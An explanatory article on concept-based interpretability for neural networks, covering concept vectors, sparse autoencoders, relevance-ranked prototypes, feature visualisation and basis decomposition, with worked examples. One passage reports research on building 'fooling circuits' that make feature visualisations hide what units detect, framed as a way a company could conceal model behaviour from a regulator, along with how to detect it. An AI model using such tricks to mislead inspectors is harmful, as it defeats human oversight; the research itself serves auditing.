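# Inspecting neural networks through concepts, and locating concepts in individual inputs

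## What concept analysis finds inside a network and what a reviewer can inspect

Concept analysis is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence that links properties people can name or recognise, such as "stripes", "wheel" or "red", to the numbers a trained neural network computes between its input and its answer. A concept is a property that someone has linked to the network in this way. It can be a colour, a texture, a part or a whole object, and it need not be one of the network's answers. For example, an analyst may want to know whether anything inside a pedestrian detector corresponds to "head" or "leg", though the detector's output is "pedestrian". Most of the work concerns images, and *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty such methods for computer vision.

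Part of the demand for concept analysis comes from industries where people must read the software they certify. Schwalbe's example is ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which treats manual inspection of algorithms as an important safety measure. An engineer can read a braking routine line by line, but nobody can do that with a large set of trained weights. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) weighted the methods the standard recommends by the strength of each recommendation, then estimated what share still applies when engineers have a full specification but cannot interpret the implementation. About 97 per cent of the testing methods still applied, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods, which include inspections and walkthroughs. They added that a person walking through a pedestrian classifier could spot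 bad logic even without a specification, since everybody is an expert on what pedestrians look like. Concept analysis tries to give that person something readable to inspect.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) now lists the software part of ISO 26262 for revision, but the current edition is still ISO (2018). A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), covers AI in road vehicles and describes properties that can support a safety claim, but it does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

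### From pixels to activations

In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) used a small traffic-sign classifier to show where concept analysis could fit in a safety case. It would support the claim that the network uses the concepts its task requires, which for speed-limit signs include the digits. Their network sorts 48 × 48 pixel images into 15 classes of German signs with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

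A network of this kind is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes another, and the numbers it computes for one input are its activations. The first four blocks here are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters of 3 × 3 positions across the grid it receives and computes how well the values around each position match each filter. The network sets negative results to zero, then keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 square, which halves the width and height of the grid. The result is a feature map, a grid with one activation per filter at each position. A position deep in the network roughly corresponds to a patch of the image, and the patch grows from block to block. After the fourth block, dense layers combine the activations from all positions, and the last layer gives one score per class.

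Analysts must choose which layer to inspect. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) explains that they commonly choose the last layer before the output because later layers draw on larger areas of the image and capture more abstract concepts.

In the traffic-sign classifier, that layer is dense and has no spatial positions, so Schwalbe and Schels used the third convolutional layer instead. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that positions match pixels even less closely in vision transformers, a newer design in which every patch of the image exchanges information with every other.

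### Three ways to tie a concept to activations

The simplest link runs through a single unit, meaning one neuron or one convolutional filter. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, starts from images in which people have outlined each concept. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe the procedure: keep the positions where the filter's activation exceeds a threshold, scale this mask $M(x)$ up to the size of the image $x$, and compare it with the outlined area $L_C(x)$ of concept $C$ over the whole dataset:

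$$\mathrm{IoU}(C)=\frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L_C(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L_C(x)|}$$

The ratio, "intersection over union", is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If it passes a set threshold, the filter gets the concept's name. This only works for concepts that somebody has outlined. A later method, CLIP-Dissect, does not need outlines. It takes the images that activate a unit most and uses a vision-language model to find which of 20,000 common English words fits them best.

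Concepts do not always sit in one unit, though, and weighted combinations of filters often represent them better. This leads to the concept vector, a direction in a layer's activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect examples of a concept, say striped textures, and a set of random images, and run both through the network. If the chosen layer has width $w$, height $h$ and $c$ channels (one per filter), they flatten its activations into a single list $a$ of $w \times h \times c$ numbers. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets:

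$$s(a)=v\cdot a+b$$

The score $s$ is positive on the concept's side of the boundary and negative on the other. The vector $v$, which stands at right angles to the boundary, is the concept vector, and the classifier as a whole is a concept detector. One common way to train it is ridge regression. With $y_i=+1$ for concept examples and $-1$ for the rest, and leaving out the constant $b$, it picks the $v$ that minimises

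$$\sum_i (y_i - v\cdot a_i)^2+\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. A cheaper recipe needs no training at all. It subtracts the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images:

$$v_{\text{diff}}=\bar a_{\text{concept}}-\bar a_{\text{random}}$$

*Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that with equal numbers of concept and random images and a large enough $\lambda$, ridge regression gives the difference of means, up to a scale factor. With a small $\lambda$ the two directions can differ, because the classifier may give weight to any unit that helps separate the sets, even one that only cancels noise in another unit. Both recipes depend on the random images as well as the concept images. Schnoor and colleagues consider this a weakness, because the choice of random images is rather arbitrary,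 and say that earlier work largely overlooked it.

In the traffic-sign experiment, Schwalbe and Schels built a detector for the digit "3" that reads a window of 3 × 4 positions at a time, because a window covering only the lower half of a digit cannot distinguish a "3" from a "5". For the same network and digit, the overlap between the detector's output and the digit's true area ranged from 0.011 to 0.473, depending on the training objective and whether they pretrained the detector's weights. A good detector therefore shows that the information can be read from the network, but a poor one is only weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

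Concept vectors need labelled examples, so they can only find what the analyst thought to look for. The alternative is to learn a dictionary of candidate concepts from the activations alone. Matrix factorisation does this by stacking the activations into a table $A$, with one row per position and one column per channel, and approximating it as a product:

$$A\approx S\,P$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept vector, and $S$ holds the amount of each concept at each position. Schwalbe reports that non-negative factorisation, which allows no negative amounts, gave more interpretable concepts than clustering or principal component analysis.

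A sparse autoencoder serves the same purpose with a small trained network. It computes a list of amounts $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wa+b)$ from the activations $a$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and rebuilds the activations as $\hat a=Dz+d$. The columns of $D$ form the dictionary, which is usually large. Training keeps the error $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2$ small and penalizes the size of $z$, so that most entries of $z$ are zero for any given input. In 2024, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues described sparse autoencoders as a tool for language models that could be carried over to vision. Researchers now use them on image models too.

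With either kind of dictionary, a person has to look at what activates an entry and decide what to call it. The reconstruction is also inexact, and the residual $a-\hat a$ may contain something the network uses.

### Three questions about one prediction

Suppose the classifier correctly labels a 30 km/h sign, and the detector for "3" gives a high score. A reviewer might ask which pixels raised the detector's score, which is input-to-concept attribution, or how much the "3" added to the network's score for "30 km/h", which is concept-to-output attribution. The reviewer might also ask which pixels mattered to the "30 km/h" score, which is the ordinary heatmap question and doesn't involve concepts. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. The easiest mistake is to conclude that the network used a concept because the concept is present.

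A model described in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) makes the gap visible. It is a concept bottleneck model, a network that computes its answer from a layer of named concepts. For image $i$, the score of class $y$ is

$$\sum_c a_{y,c}\,\tilde z_{i,c}+d_y$$

where $\tilde z_{i,c}$ is the standardised response of concept $c$, $a_{y,c}$ is a learned weight and $d_y$ is a constant for the class. Each concept also has its own map of the evidence behind its response. Take a concept whose map falls exactly on the right part of the object and whose response is 2.5. With a weight of 0.8 it adds 2.0 to the class score. With a weight of zero it adds nothing, on this image or any other, and the map looks the same in both cases. The concept is present and correctly located, and that class score does not depend on it.

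An ordinary network has no such weight to look up, so the analyst trains a separate detector after the network has been trained. Lee, Lanza and Wermter warn that in language models, a probe (a classifier trained to read grammatical features from a layer) may pick up a correlation that the model itself never uses. Testing whether a concept affects the output requires a separate measurement, such as Kim and colleagues' sensitivity score, which tracks how a class score changes as the activations move along the concept vector.

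*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) distinguishes activation from relevance in a network that predicts, from a DNA sequence, how accessible the DNA is in different cell types. Each unit gets an activation score, which is its strongest response anywhere in the sequence, and a relevance score for each cell type. Only the relevance score can vary by cell type, because it also reflects how later layers use the unit.

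### What a heatmap leaves open

A heatmap scores each input region by its contribution to a number the network computed. Gradient methods calculate how fast that number would change if each pixel changed slightly. Occlusion methods cover or alter parts of the input and measure how much the number changes. Relevance propagation starts from the number and works backwards through the layers, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it, until the shares reach the pixels.

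A map computed for a class score shows where in the image the evidence was, but not what it was. If the map for the 30 km/h sign highlights the "3", the network may have responded to the shape of the digit, to one curved stroke, or to dark marks on a pale background. Kim and colleagues describe maps for two cat pictures, one with brighter ears than the other, and ask how important ears were to the prediction "cat". The maps are not enough to tell, because each covers only one picture and the user cannot choose which concepts they pick up.

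The same three families work just as well when they start from a concept detector's score. The map then shows where in the input the evidence for that concept lay, which is the first kind of manual inspection in Schwalbe's review.

### What a reviewer can look at

Schwalbe lists two qualitative methods. Local input-to-concept attribution treats the attached detector like one of the network's own outputs and draws a heatmap for it. Concept prototypes give an impression of how the model represents the concept, using example images, cropped patches, or synthetic images optimised to raise the detector's score.

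Kim and colleagues had already used another simple check, which sorts a set of images by how closely their activations align with the concept vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. This result reflects the photographs that defined "CEO" as much as the network, and a reviewer would want to know it before trusting any heatmap made with that vector.

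Some units also respond to the absence of a pattern, which a reviewer would miss by looking only at the patches that activate them most. *What is Missing?* (2026) therefore shows the patches that activate a unit least. Pasting these patches into an image strongly suppressed the units' activations, while pasting in random patches had little effect. In networks that distinguish closely related species, the suppressing patterns seem to come from the related species.

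A reviewer can also change a unit and observe the effect. *Linking in Style* (2024) perturbs units one at a time, renders the new image and records the classifier's new prediction. One unit strongly affected the probabilities of every example class except the Border Collie. This tests whether the classifier uses a unit more directly than a static picture does, although the rendered image may also change in ways the reviewer doesn't notice.

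*Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) analyzes whole classes rather than single images. It trains a detector for each concept at every layer and averages the detector's output over all images of a class, so a reviewer can follow the concept through the network. If a background such as water remains easy to detect in one bird class up to the last layers, the reviewer has a reason to test whether the prediction depends on it.

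Automatically generated names for units need checking too. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) takes candidate names from CLIP-Dissect, GPT-4 and a symbolic method called concept induction. It then collects images for each candidate and trains a classifier to test whether the layer's activations separate images with the concept from images without it.

A large network has far more units than anyone can look through, so the DNA study uses tests to narrow them down before a reviewer inspects any. It groups units with similar scores into a tree and tests, from the top down, whether each group carries information about the target beyond what the rest of the layer provides. It tests the smaller groups within a group only if that group passes, and it limits the chance of even one false finding across the tree. The reviewer then draws attribution maps for the units that remain.

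## Showing what a concept looks like to the model

A unit or a concept vector is a list of numbers, so people need prototypes, pictures that represent the concept, to interpret it. These pictures matter more than most illustrations because people name the concept from them. If an analyst names a filter "wheel" based on eight photographs, readers who later see a heatmap for that filter will assume it shows where the wheels are.

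### The strongest examples in a dataset

The simplest prototypes are photographs the analyst already has. The analyst runs a dataset through the network, ranks the images by how strongly they activate the concept, and shows the top few. A convolutional filter has one activation $z_i(x)$ at each position $i$ of the feature map, so the ranking needs a rule for combining them. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe two common rules:

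$$T^{\text{act}}_{\text{sum}}(x)=\sum_i z_i(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{\text{act}}_{\max}(x)=\max_i z_i(x)$$

The sum favours images where the concept appears in many places, as textures do, while the maximum favours images with one strong instance, even if it occupies only a small part of the photograph. For a concept vector, the detector's score at each position takes the place of $z_i$.

A whole photograph contains many things besides the concept, so analysts often crop it to the receptive field of the most active position. This is the part of the image that can affect the activation there, and it sets an upper limit on the size of the concept. Analysts can narrow the view further with a heatmap for the filter, blacking out areas that score below, say, 40 per cent of the map's maximum. Achtibat and colleagues demonstrate this on a filter whose top photographs had nothing obvious in common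 until cropping and masking made the orange and red parts stand out. Masking makes the pictures much easier to read, but also removes the context a reviewer would need to notice that the heatmap highlighted the wrong region.

A page of top examples leaves out the inputs that activate a unit less strongly. For example, a unit might respond to apples of any colour, whole or cut in half. If red apples activate it slightly more, the top eight pictures may all be red, and the reviewer will label the unit "red apple".

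The weaker activations may also be the ones the network uses. Suppose a unit in the next layer combines the activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ of two concepts:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)$$

Let $w_1=1$, $w_2=-1$ and $b=0$. An image with $x_1=10$ and $x_2=12$ is a top example for the first concept, but the unit outputs $y=0$. An image with $x_1=4$ and $x_2=1$ gives $y=3$, but it would not be among the concept's top eight examples.

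Achtibat and colleagues measured how closely activation correlates with use in a ResNet, a standard type of image classifier. They measured use by relevance, the share of the prediction that relevance propagation assigns to a neuron. Across the neurons of one channel, average activation and average relevance had a correlation of only 0.111. For one strongly activating neuron, the correlation between activation and relevance was 0.547. These results, from a single channel and a single neuron, show that strong activation can be a poor guide to use, but they don't provide an estimate of how many uses a reviewer would miss.

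### Examples chosen by relevance

Relevance maximisation, or RelMax, keeps the ranking and changes what it ranks by. In place of the activation it puts $R_i(x\mid y)$, the relevance at position $i$ for the score of class $y$:

$$T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(x)=\sum_i R_i(x\mid y)$$

The reviewer then sees the images in which the unit contributed most to a particular answer, with a different set for each class. Achtibat and colleagues compute the relevance with concept relevance propagation, which can also trace one unit's contribution back to the pixels.

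The main example is a photograph from the class "safe" (the kind with a lock), classified by VGG-16, an older image classifier. The ordinary heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the picture, where there was a watermark. For the filters with the most relevance in that band, the top examples ranked by activation suggested that the filters respond to white strokes, while those ranked by relevance showed white strokes in written characters. A reviewer who saw only the first set might have approved "white strokes" as a plausible feature of metal doors and handles. The second set points to the watermark, which has nothing to do with safes.

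"Written characters" and "white strokes" can both be accurate names for a filter, and which one is more useful depends on the prediction under review. When the researchers examined one of these filters class by class, they found that it detected similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. It also contributed to the class "puma" through the whiskers and to "spider web" through the web itself. "White strokes" covers all of these uses, while "written characters" is more useful for explaining why the filter matters for safes. Because the filter has several uses, deleting it to stop the model relying on the watermark might also damage the recognition of pumas.

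RelMax can also mislead reviewers. Its relevance scores depend on the rule that distributes them, so a fault in the rule affects which images reviewers see. A unit that counts against a class gets negative relevance, which puts its examples at the bottom of the list, and reviewers will miss them unless they also sort in the opposite order. Like ranking by activation, RelMax can only return images in the dataset, so neither method will show that a unit also responds to something missing from it.

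### Images optimised to raise the score

Synthetic images don't have that limit. The analyst starts from an arbitrary image $x$ and changes its pixels step by step to increase the concept's score. For a concept vector $v$ and activations $a(x)$, the aim is

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\; v\cdot a(x)$$

Kim and colleagues used DeepDream to show what a concept looks like to the model. Starting from a random image, they produced patterns for the vectors representing knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies. They compared the patterns by eye with their own idea of each concept and judged that the vectors reflected the concepts. This is a weak test because people easily see a corgi when they expect one.

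Without constraints, the search tends to produce adversarial images, which raise the score through patterns that people can't recognise. Developers therefore penalise fine-grained noise, require the pattern to still raise the score when the image is shifted slightly, or restrict the search to images that resemble natural ones. Each measure makes the picture easier to look at but also adds something that did not come from the concept. Even so, user studies have found synthetic images harder to interpret than real examples.

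Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Concept backpropagation*, start from a real input instead and look for a small change that gives the concept detector a chosen score. The reviewer sees the image before and after, so the difference shows what the detector responds to. Their first attempts with images failed in an instructive way: the search met the target by adding a lot of faint noise. They then added an autoencoder, a network whose encoder $E$ compresses an image into a short code and whose decoder $D$ rebuilds the image from it. The search now changes the code by $\delta$, which gives a new image $x'=D(E(x)+\delta)$, and minimises

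$$\lambda_1\,\bigl|s(a(x'))-o\bigr|+\lambda_2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert_2$$

Here $s$ is the detector's score and $o$ is the score the analyst wants. The first term moves the image towards the concept, and the second keeps it close to the original.

The changes can reveal that a network mixes a concept with something else. In a small model of house prices, the researchers raised the score for "bedrooms per occupant". In three of five examples, the search also increased the average number of rooms, which is not part of that ratio. They concluded that it may be better to consider these quantities together than to assume that the model represents the ratio separately. But the search itself can also cause side effects. In a model that plays chess on a 6 × 6 board, the search could add or remove pieces, and many solutions introduced pieces that seemed irrelevant to the concept, "threat on the queen".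 Hammersborg and Strümke strongly suspected that this happened because a piece can only be present or absent.

The weights also strongly affect the result. For a picture of a garment and the concept "lightness", Hammersborg and Strümke kept $\lambda_1$ at 1, set $\lambda_2$ to 0.1, 0.75 and 5, and got three very different images. Since the method takes little compute, they suggest generating many versions. A reviewer who receives only one should ask for the others. They tested the method only on small models, with images of digits and clothes.

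### How far to trust a synthetic image

A feature visualisation is an image optimised for one of the network's own units. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which these images are unrelated to what the units respond to in photographs.

Their first trick, a "fooling circuit", combines two units of the image classifier Inception-V1, one for feathers and one for doughnuts. A small added classifier checks whether the network's input is a photograph or a synthetic image. This is easy because the optimisation starts from random noise and its images never look like photographs, and the added classifier got 99.49 per cent of cases right. The circuit passes on the feather activation for a photograph and the doughnut activation for a synthetic image. Optimising an image for this circuit therefore produces a doughnut, although the circuit detects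 feathers in photographs. The researchers repeated the trick for every unit in the last layer and could shuffle the whole layer's pictures. In another version, the visualisations showed the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

The second trick needs no added classifier. It uses the fact that optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues took the output $y$ of a layer in a ResNet and added an extra term:

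$$\bar y=y+\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{Conv}(x,\bar\Theta)+b\bigr)$$

Here $\bar\Theta$ is a new set of filters and $b$ is a constant. They made $b$ so negative that the term stays at zero for natural images. During optimisation the activations rise past the threshold set by $b$, and the new filters determine the picture. All 512 units of the layer then produced nearly the same visualisation, but the accuracy did not change.

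Both tricks require control over the model, a scenario the researchers say may rarely be plausible. Their example is a company that wants to hide part of a model's behaviour from a regulator. The regulator could detect this fairly simply by comparing the units' synthetic images with their top dataset examples. The two would not match, because the manipulated units still respond to photographs as before.

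More troublingly, visualisations can also mislead in ordinary networks that nobody has manipulated. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that a good visualisation of "cat" should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations layer by layer, using pairs of photographs from the same class and from different classes as reference points. In standard networks, the visualisations and natural images activated largely different units. The researchers also prove that feature visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only when the analyst already knows a lot about the network, which is seldom true of the networks people want to inspect. They still consider the method useful for studying what units represent. A reviewer can use a synthetic image to get an idea of what to look for, then check that idea against real inputs.

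### One vector for each image

Prototypes show selected points, and a concept vector averages over all the points. Either can hide that the network represents "car" as several different things. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, therefore compute a separate vector for each image, called a local concept embedding (LoCE), and study how these vectors are distributed. They found that fitting a single vector to as few as 50 to 100 images already averages out the less common variants of a concept.

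The method needs images in which somebody has outlined the concept. For one image, it gives each channel $k$ of the layer a weight $v_k$, adds up the weighted channels and scales the result to a grid of 100 × 100 positions. A sigmoid function then turns each value into a number $m_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The outline, on the same grid, has $c_{ij}=1$ inside the concept and 0 outside. Training adjusts the weights to increase the agreement

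$$\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl(\alpha\, m_{ij}c_{ij}+(1-\alpha)(1-m_{ij})(1-c_{ij})\Bigr),\qquad \alpha=1-\frac{|c|}{hw}$$

where $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the grid and $|c|$ is the number of positions inside the outline. The factor $\alpha$ gives small objects more weight, since otherwise the background would dominate. The resulting vector describes what separates this car from this background.

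The analyst then groups the vectors, either by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups into a tree, or by projecting them into two dimensions and fitting a Gaussian mixture. The second method is easier to visualize but distorts the distances between vectors. The analyst then looks at the images in a cluster, which include ordinary and marginal cases as well as the strongest ones.

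Mikriukov and colleagues tried this on six networks, mostly with 3,212 outlined objects from 19 categories of MS COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. In the two object detectors, the clusters for "car" separated near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four image classifiers, the clusters showed only near and middle-distance cars, perhaps because those networks were trained on pictures of a single large object. The researchers chose the cut-off for these clusters by hand, so the number of sub-concepts depends partly on that choice.

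To measure confusion between concepts, they clustered the vectors of all categories together and calculated purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common category in their cluster. A purity of 1 would mean that no cluster mixes categories. In the best layer tested for each network, purity ranged from 0.30 for MobileNetV3 to 0.61 for SWIN, a vision transformer. Purity differed greatly between layers. In the detector DETR, it was 0.48 in the second encoder layer and 0.22 in the last. Across the experiments, more than 20 per cent of the vectors' nearest neighbours came from a different category.

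Cars, trucks and buses overlapped in every network. The researchers examined the mixed clusters and found two causes. Some vehicles had been outlined twice, labelled once as a car and once as a truck. The "truck" category was also very broad, since it included vans, pickups and articulated lorries, and trucks turned up in clusters that otherwise separated cars from buses quite well. Both problems should be fixed by correcting the data, but a single "truck" vector would not have revealed them.

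Outliers are the vectors with the largest total distance to the others in their category. They included vectors for a capybara with only its contour marked, a "person" with only a hand visible, and cats in blurred or distorted images. Reviewers can use outliers to find bad labels and unusual cases. Mikriukov and colleagues leave open whether the network also makes more wrong predictions on these images, so reviewers would need to test this before treating an outlier as a fault.

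The background strongly influences these vectors. Images of people formed clusters around tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing, and in three of the networks "boat" lay close to "elephant", apparently because both appeared near water. The researchers consider this sensitivity useful because it can expose a bias in the data. It also means that a cluster may represent a kind of scene rather than a kind of object. Some images are left out because training finds no usable vector for them. In the last layer tested, this happened for 0.2 per cent of images in DETR and 10.2 per cent in ViT, another vision transformer. Very small objects are a common cause, so the method may miss the distant objects that a road-safety reviewer would most like to see.

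Averaging the vectors within a cluster gives a concept vector for one sub-concept. When the researchers picked the best-matching cluster for each image, these averages outlined objects about as well as Net2Vec, an established method that fits one vector to the whole dataset. An average over all clusters did worse.

### Testing a name interactively

A set of pictures is seldom enough to decide what to call a concept. Photographs of a clock and a ball could stand for "roundness", "smooth surface" or "household object". To choose between these labels, the reviewer needs cases that fit one label but not another, and two recent tools help to find them.

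Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, score every pair of a neuron and a labelled concept. The saliency of neuron $i$ for concept $j$ is the mutual information between the neuron's activations and the concept's labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. It measures how much one reveals about the other. The selectivity is that concept's share of the neuron's total:

$$\text{selectivity}(i,j)=\frac{\text{saliency}(i,j)}{\sum_c \text{saliency}(i,c)}$$

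Both scores use the activations on all samples, including weak activations. The tool shuffles the samples' labels many times to estimate what scores arise by chance, and by default it displays only significant pairs. Users can browse the whole network or a single layer, neuron or concept.

Knauer and colleagues tried it on TabPFN, a network for data in tables, using records from a hospital's emergency department, with diagnosis codes as the concepts. Fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for a concept. One of them responded to disorders of fluid and salt balance but much less to volume depletion, a related diagnosis, and this difference helps to rule out a broader name for the neuron. But selectivity only compares concepts on the list, so a neuron can look highly selective for the wrong concept if the right one is missing.

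Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, built a tool for inspecting the dictionary entries that sparse autoencoders find in language models. A user types in a concept, and the tool suggests layers and entries whose descriptions match it. Another language model wrote these descriptions from the passages that activate each entry most, so they have the same weakness as top image examples. ConceptViz therefore also samples passages with weaker activations. It ranks all the passages by activation and by similarity to the description, then plots one rank against the other. Passages far from the diagonal are worth reading because they either activate the entry without fitting the description or fit the description without activating the entry.

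In one trial, a user examined an entry described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". The plot showed a passage with high activation and low similarity, in which "plant" meant a factory, so the entry seemed to respond mainly to the word itself. The user then strengthened and weakened the entry while the model continued a sentence about a beautiful garden. Strengthening it produced more botanical vocabulary and weakening it moved the text away from plants, so the entry was also linked to vegetation.

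Users can also type in their own test cases. In a second trial, two entries responded to the names of superheroes, so the user tried other kinds of hero to tell them apart. One responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that this entry stood for characters from entertainment franchises and the other for heroes in general.

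## Splitting a prediction's score into concepts with one heatmap each

Once a concept vector has a name, a reviewer will want to know how much the concept added to a particular prediction, and which part of the image that contribution came from. This is easy to calculate for many image classifiers because they average their last feature map over all positions, then compute each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) use this structure in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* to split a class score into named concepts, each with its own heatmap, and an unnamed remainder.

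### From class weights to concept heatmaps

Let $A_p$ be the activations at position $p$, and let $a$ be their average over all $N$ positions. The score of a class is

$$f=w\cdot a+b,\qquad a=\frac1N\sum_p A_p$$

where $w$ holds the class's weights, one per channel, and $b$ is a constant. The weights themselves are hard to read, because few channels have a clear meaning. Zhou and colleagues therefore rewrite them as a sum of concept vectors $v_i$ and a residual $r$:

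$$w=\beta_1v_1+\dots+\beta_nv_n+r,\qquad \beta_i>0$$

The concept vectors come from Broden, a collection of images in which people have outlined objects, parts, colours and materials. Zhou and colleagues kept the 660 objects and parts that had at least ten images each. For each one, they trained a concept detector that uses the activations at a single position. The length of the resulting vector depends on details of the training, so they subtracted its mean and scaled it to length 1.

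Ordinary least squares would give the coefficients $\beta_i$ in one step, but it would spread the weights over all 660 concepts and make some coefficients negative. Zhou and colleagues wanted short lists, and they thought people would find "not a sofa" harder to understand than "sofa". They build the list greedily instead. With $n$ concepts already chosen, the search tries every remaining candidate $v$, refits all the coefficients without letting any go negative, and keeps the candidate that leaves the shortest residual:

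$$\min_{v}\;\min_{\beta\ge 0}\;\lVert w-\beta_1v_1-\dots-\beta_nv_n-\beta_{n+1}v\rVert$$

No image is involved so far, and the list belongs to the class. To explain one prediction, the analyst multiplies both sides by that image's average activations:

$$f=\sum_i\beta_i\,(v_i\cdot a)+r\cdot a+b$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one concept, and $r\cdot a$ is the contribution of the residual. A contribution can still be negative, because the activations may point away from the concept vector.

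The heatmaps need only one more step. Taking an average and taking a dot product are both linear, so their order makes no difference:

$$\beta_i\,(v_i\cdot a)=\frac1N\sum_p\beta_i\,(v_i\cdot A_p)$$

The values $\beta_i(v_i\cdot A_p)$ at each position $p$ form the concept's heatmap, and their average is the concept's contribution. Adding up all the heatmaps, including the residual's, gives $w\cdot A_p$ at each position, which is the class activation map (CAM), a standard heatmap for such networks.

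For a photograph classified as "topiary garden", "hedge" accounted for 21 per cent of the score, the largest share of any named concept. "Palm", "tail", "brush", "sculpture", "sheep" and "flower" accounted for between 3 and 8 per cent each. The hedges may be cut into animals, which would explain "tail" and "sheep". The residual accounted for 46 per cent.

### Credit depends on the dictionary

Each concept's percentage depends on which other vectors are in the dictionary, so it doesn't measure the network alone, even though the parts always add up to the score.

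In a small example, a network has three channels and four positions. The class is "living room", with weights $w=(3,2,1)$ and $b=0$. The dictionary contains "sofa", $v_1=(1,0,0)$, and "cushion", $v_2=(0,1,0)$. These vectors have length 1, but their means are not subtracted, to keep the numbers simple. The positions have activations $(4,0,0)$, $(0,2,0)$, $(0,0,4)$ and $(0,0,0)$, which average to $(1,\,0.5,\,1)$. The score is $3\times1+2\times0.5+1\times1=5$.

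The weights split into 3 times "sofa", 2 times "cushion" and a residual of $(0,0,1)$. "Sofa" therefore contributes 3, "cushion" 1 and the residual 1.

Now suppose another analyst trains the "cushion" vector on photographs in which the cushions mostly lie on sofas. The new vector picks up some of the sofa direction and becomes $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$. The coefficients must satisfy

$$\beta_1+0.8\,\beta_2=3,\qquad 0.6\,\beta_2=2$$

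so $\beta_2=10/3$ and $\beta_1=1/3$. "Sofa" now contributes only 0.33, and its share of the score falls from 60 per cent to about 7. "Cushion" rises from 20 per cent to about 73.

| Position | Whole score | "Sofa", old | "Cushion", old | "Sofa", new | "Cushion", new | Residual, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 1.33 | 10.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
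| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 3.67 | 1 |

The network, the image and the "sofa" vector are the same as before. The heatmaps also change. The new map for "cushion" is brightest at position 1, which the old dictionary attributed entirely to "sofa". If the new vector had pointed along $(3,2,0)$, "sofa" would have received nothing. The greedy search can also leave "sofa" out. It would pick the new "cushion" first, and adding "sofa" would then shorten the residual only from 1.02 to 1, so an analyst who wanted a short list might well stop before adding "sofa".

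Both splits are calculated correctly, but a concept's share also depends on the other concepts in the dictionary, so a reviewer should not treat it as a fact about the network alone. The two concepts' joint contribution is more stable here. It is 4 out of 5 in both splits, with the same combined heatmap. When concepts overlap as much as sofas and cushions do, their total is safer to report than their ranking. Kim and colleagues' sensitivity score for "sofa" is also the same with either dictionary, $w\cdot v_1=3$, because it depends only on the class weights and the concept's own vector. However, it doesn't measure what share of the prediction's score the concept supplied.

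Concept vectors normally overlap in practice. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) points out that vectors taken from classifiers need not be at right angles to each other, and that there may be more or fewer of them than the layer has dimensions.

The vector for a concept is also far from unique. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used the same scene classifier to train vectors for the same 32 concepts on two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. The detectors worked reasonably well on both, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two analysts can therefore both have a good "rock" detector even though their vectors point in very different directions. These vectors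 were trained with Kim and colleagues' method rather than Zhou's, so the result doesn't show how much the percentages in a decomposition would change.

### Networks whose top is not linear

Some networks, such as VGG16 and AlexNet, have several dense layers above the last feature map, so they have no single set of class weights to split. Zhou and colleagues take a substitute from Grad-CAM, a heatmap method by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It computes how fast the class score changes with each activation, then averages this over the positions to get one weight for each channel $k$:

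$$\alpha_k=\frac1N\sum_p\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{p,k}}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

$$L_p=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_kA_{p,k}\Bigr)$$

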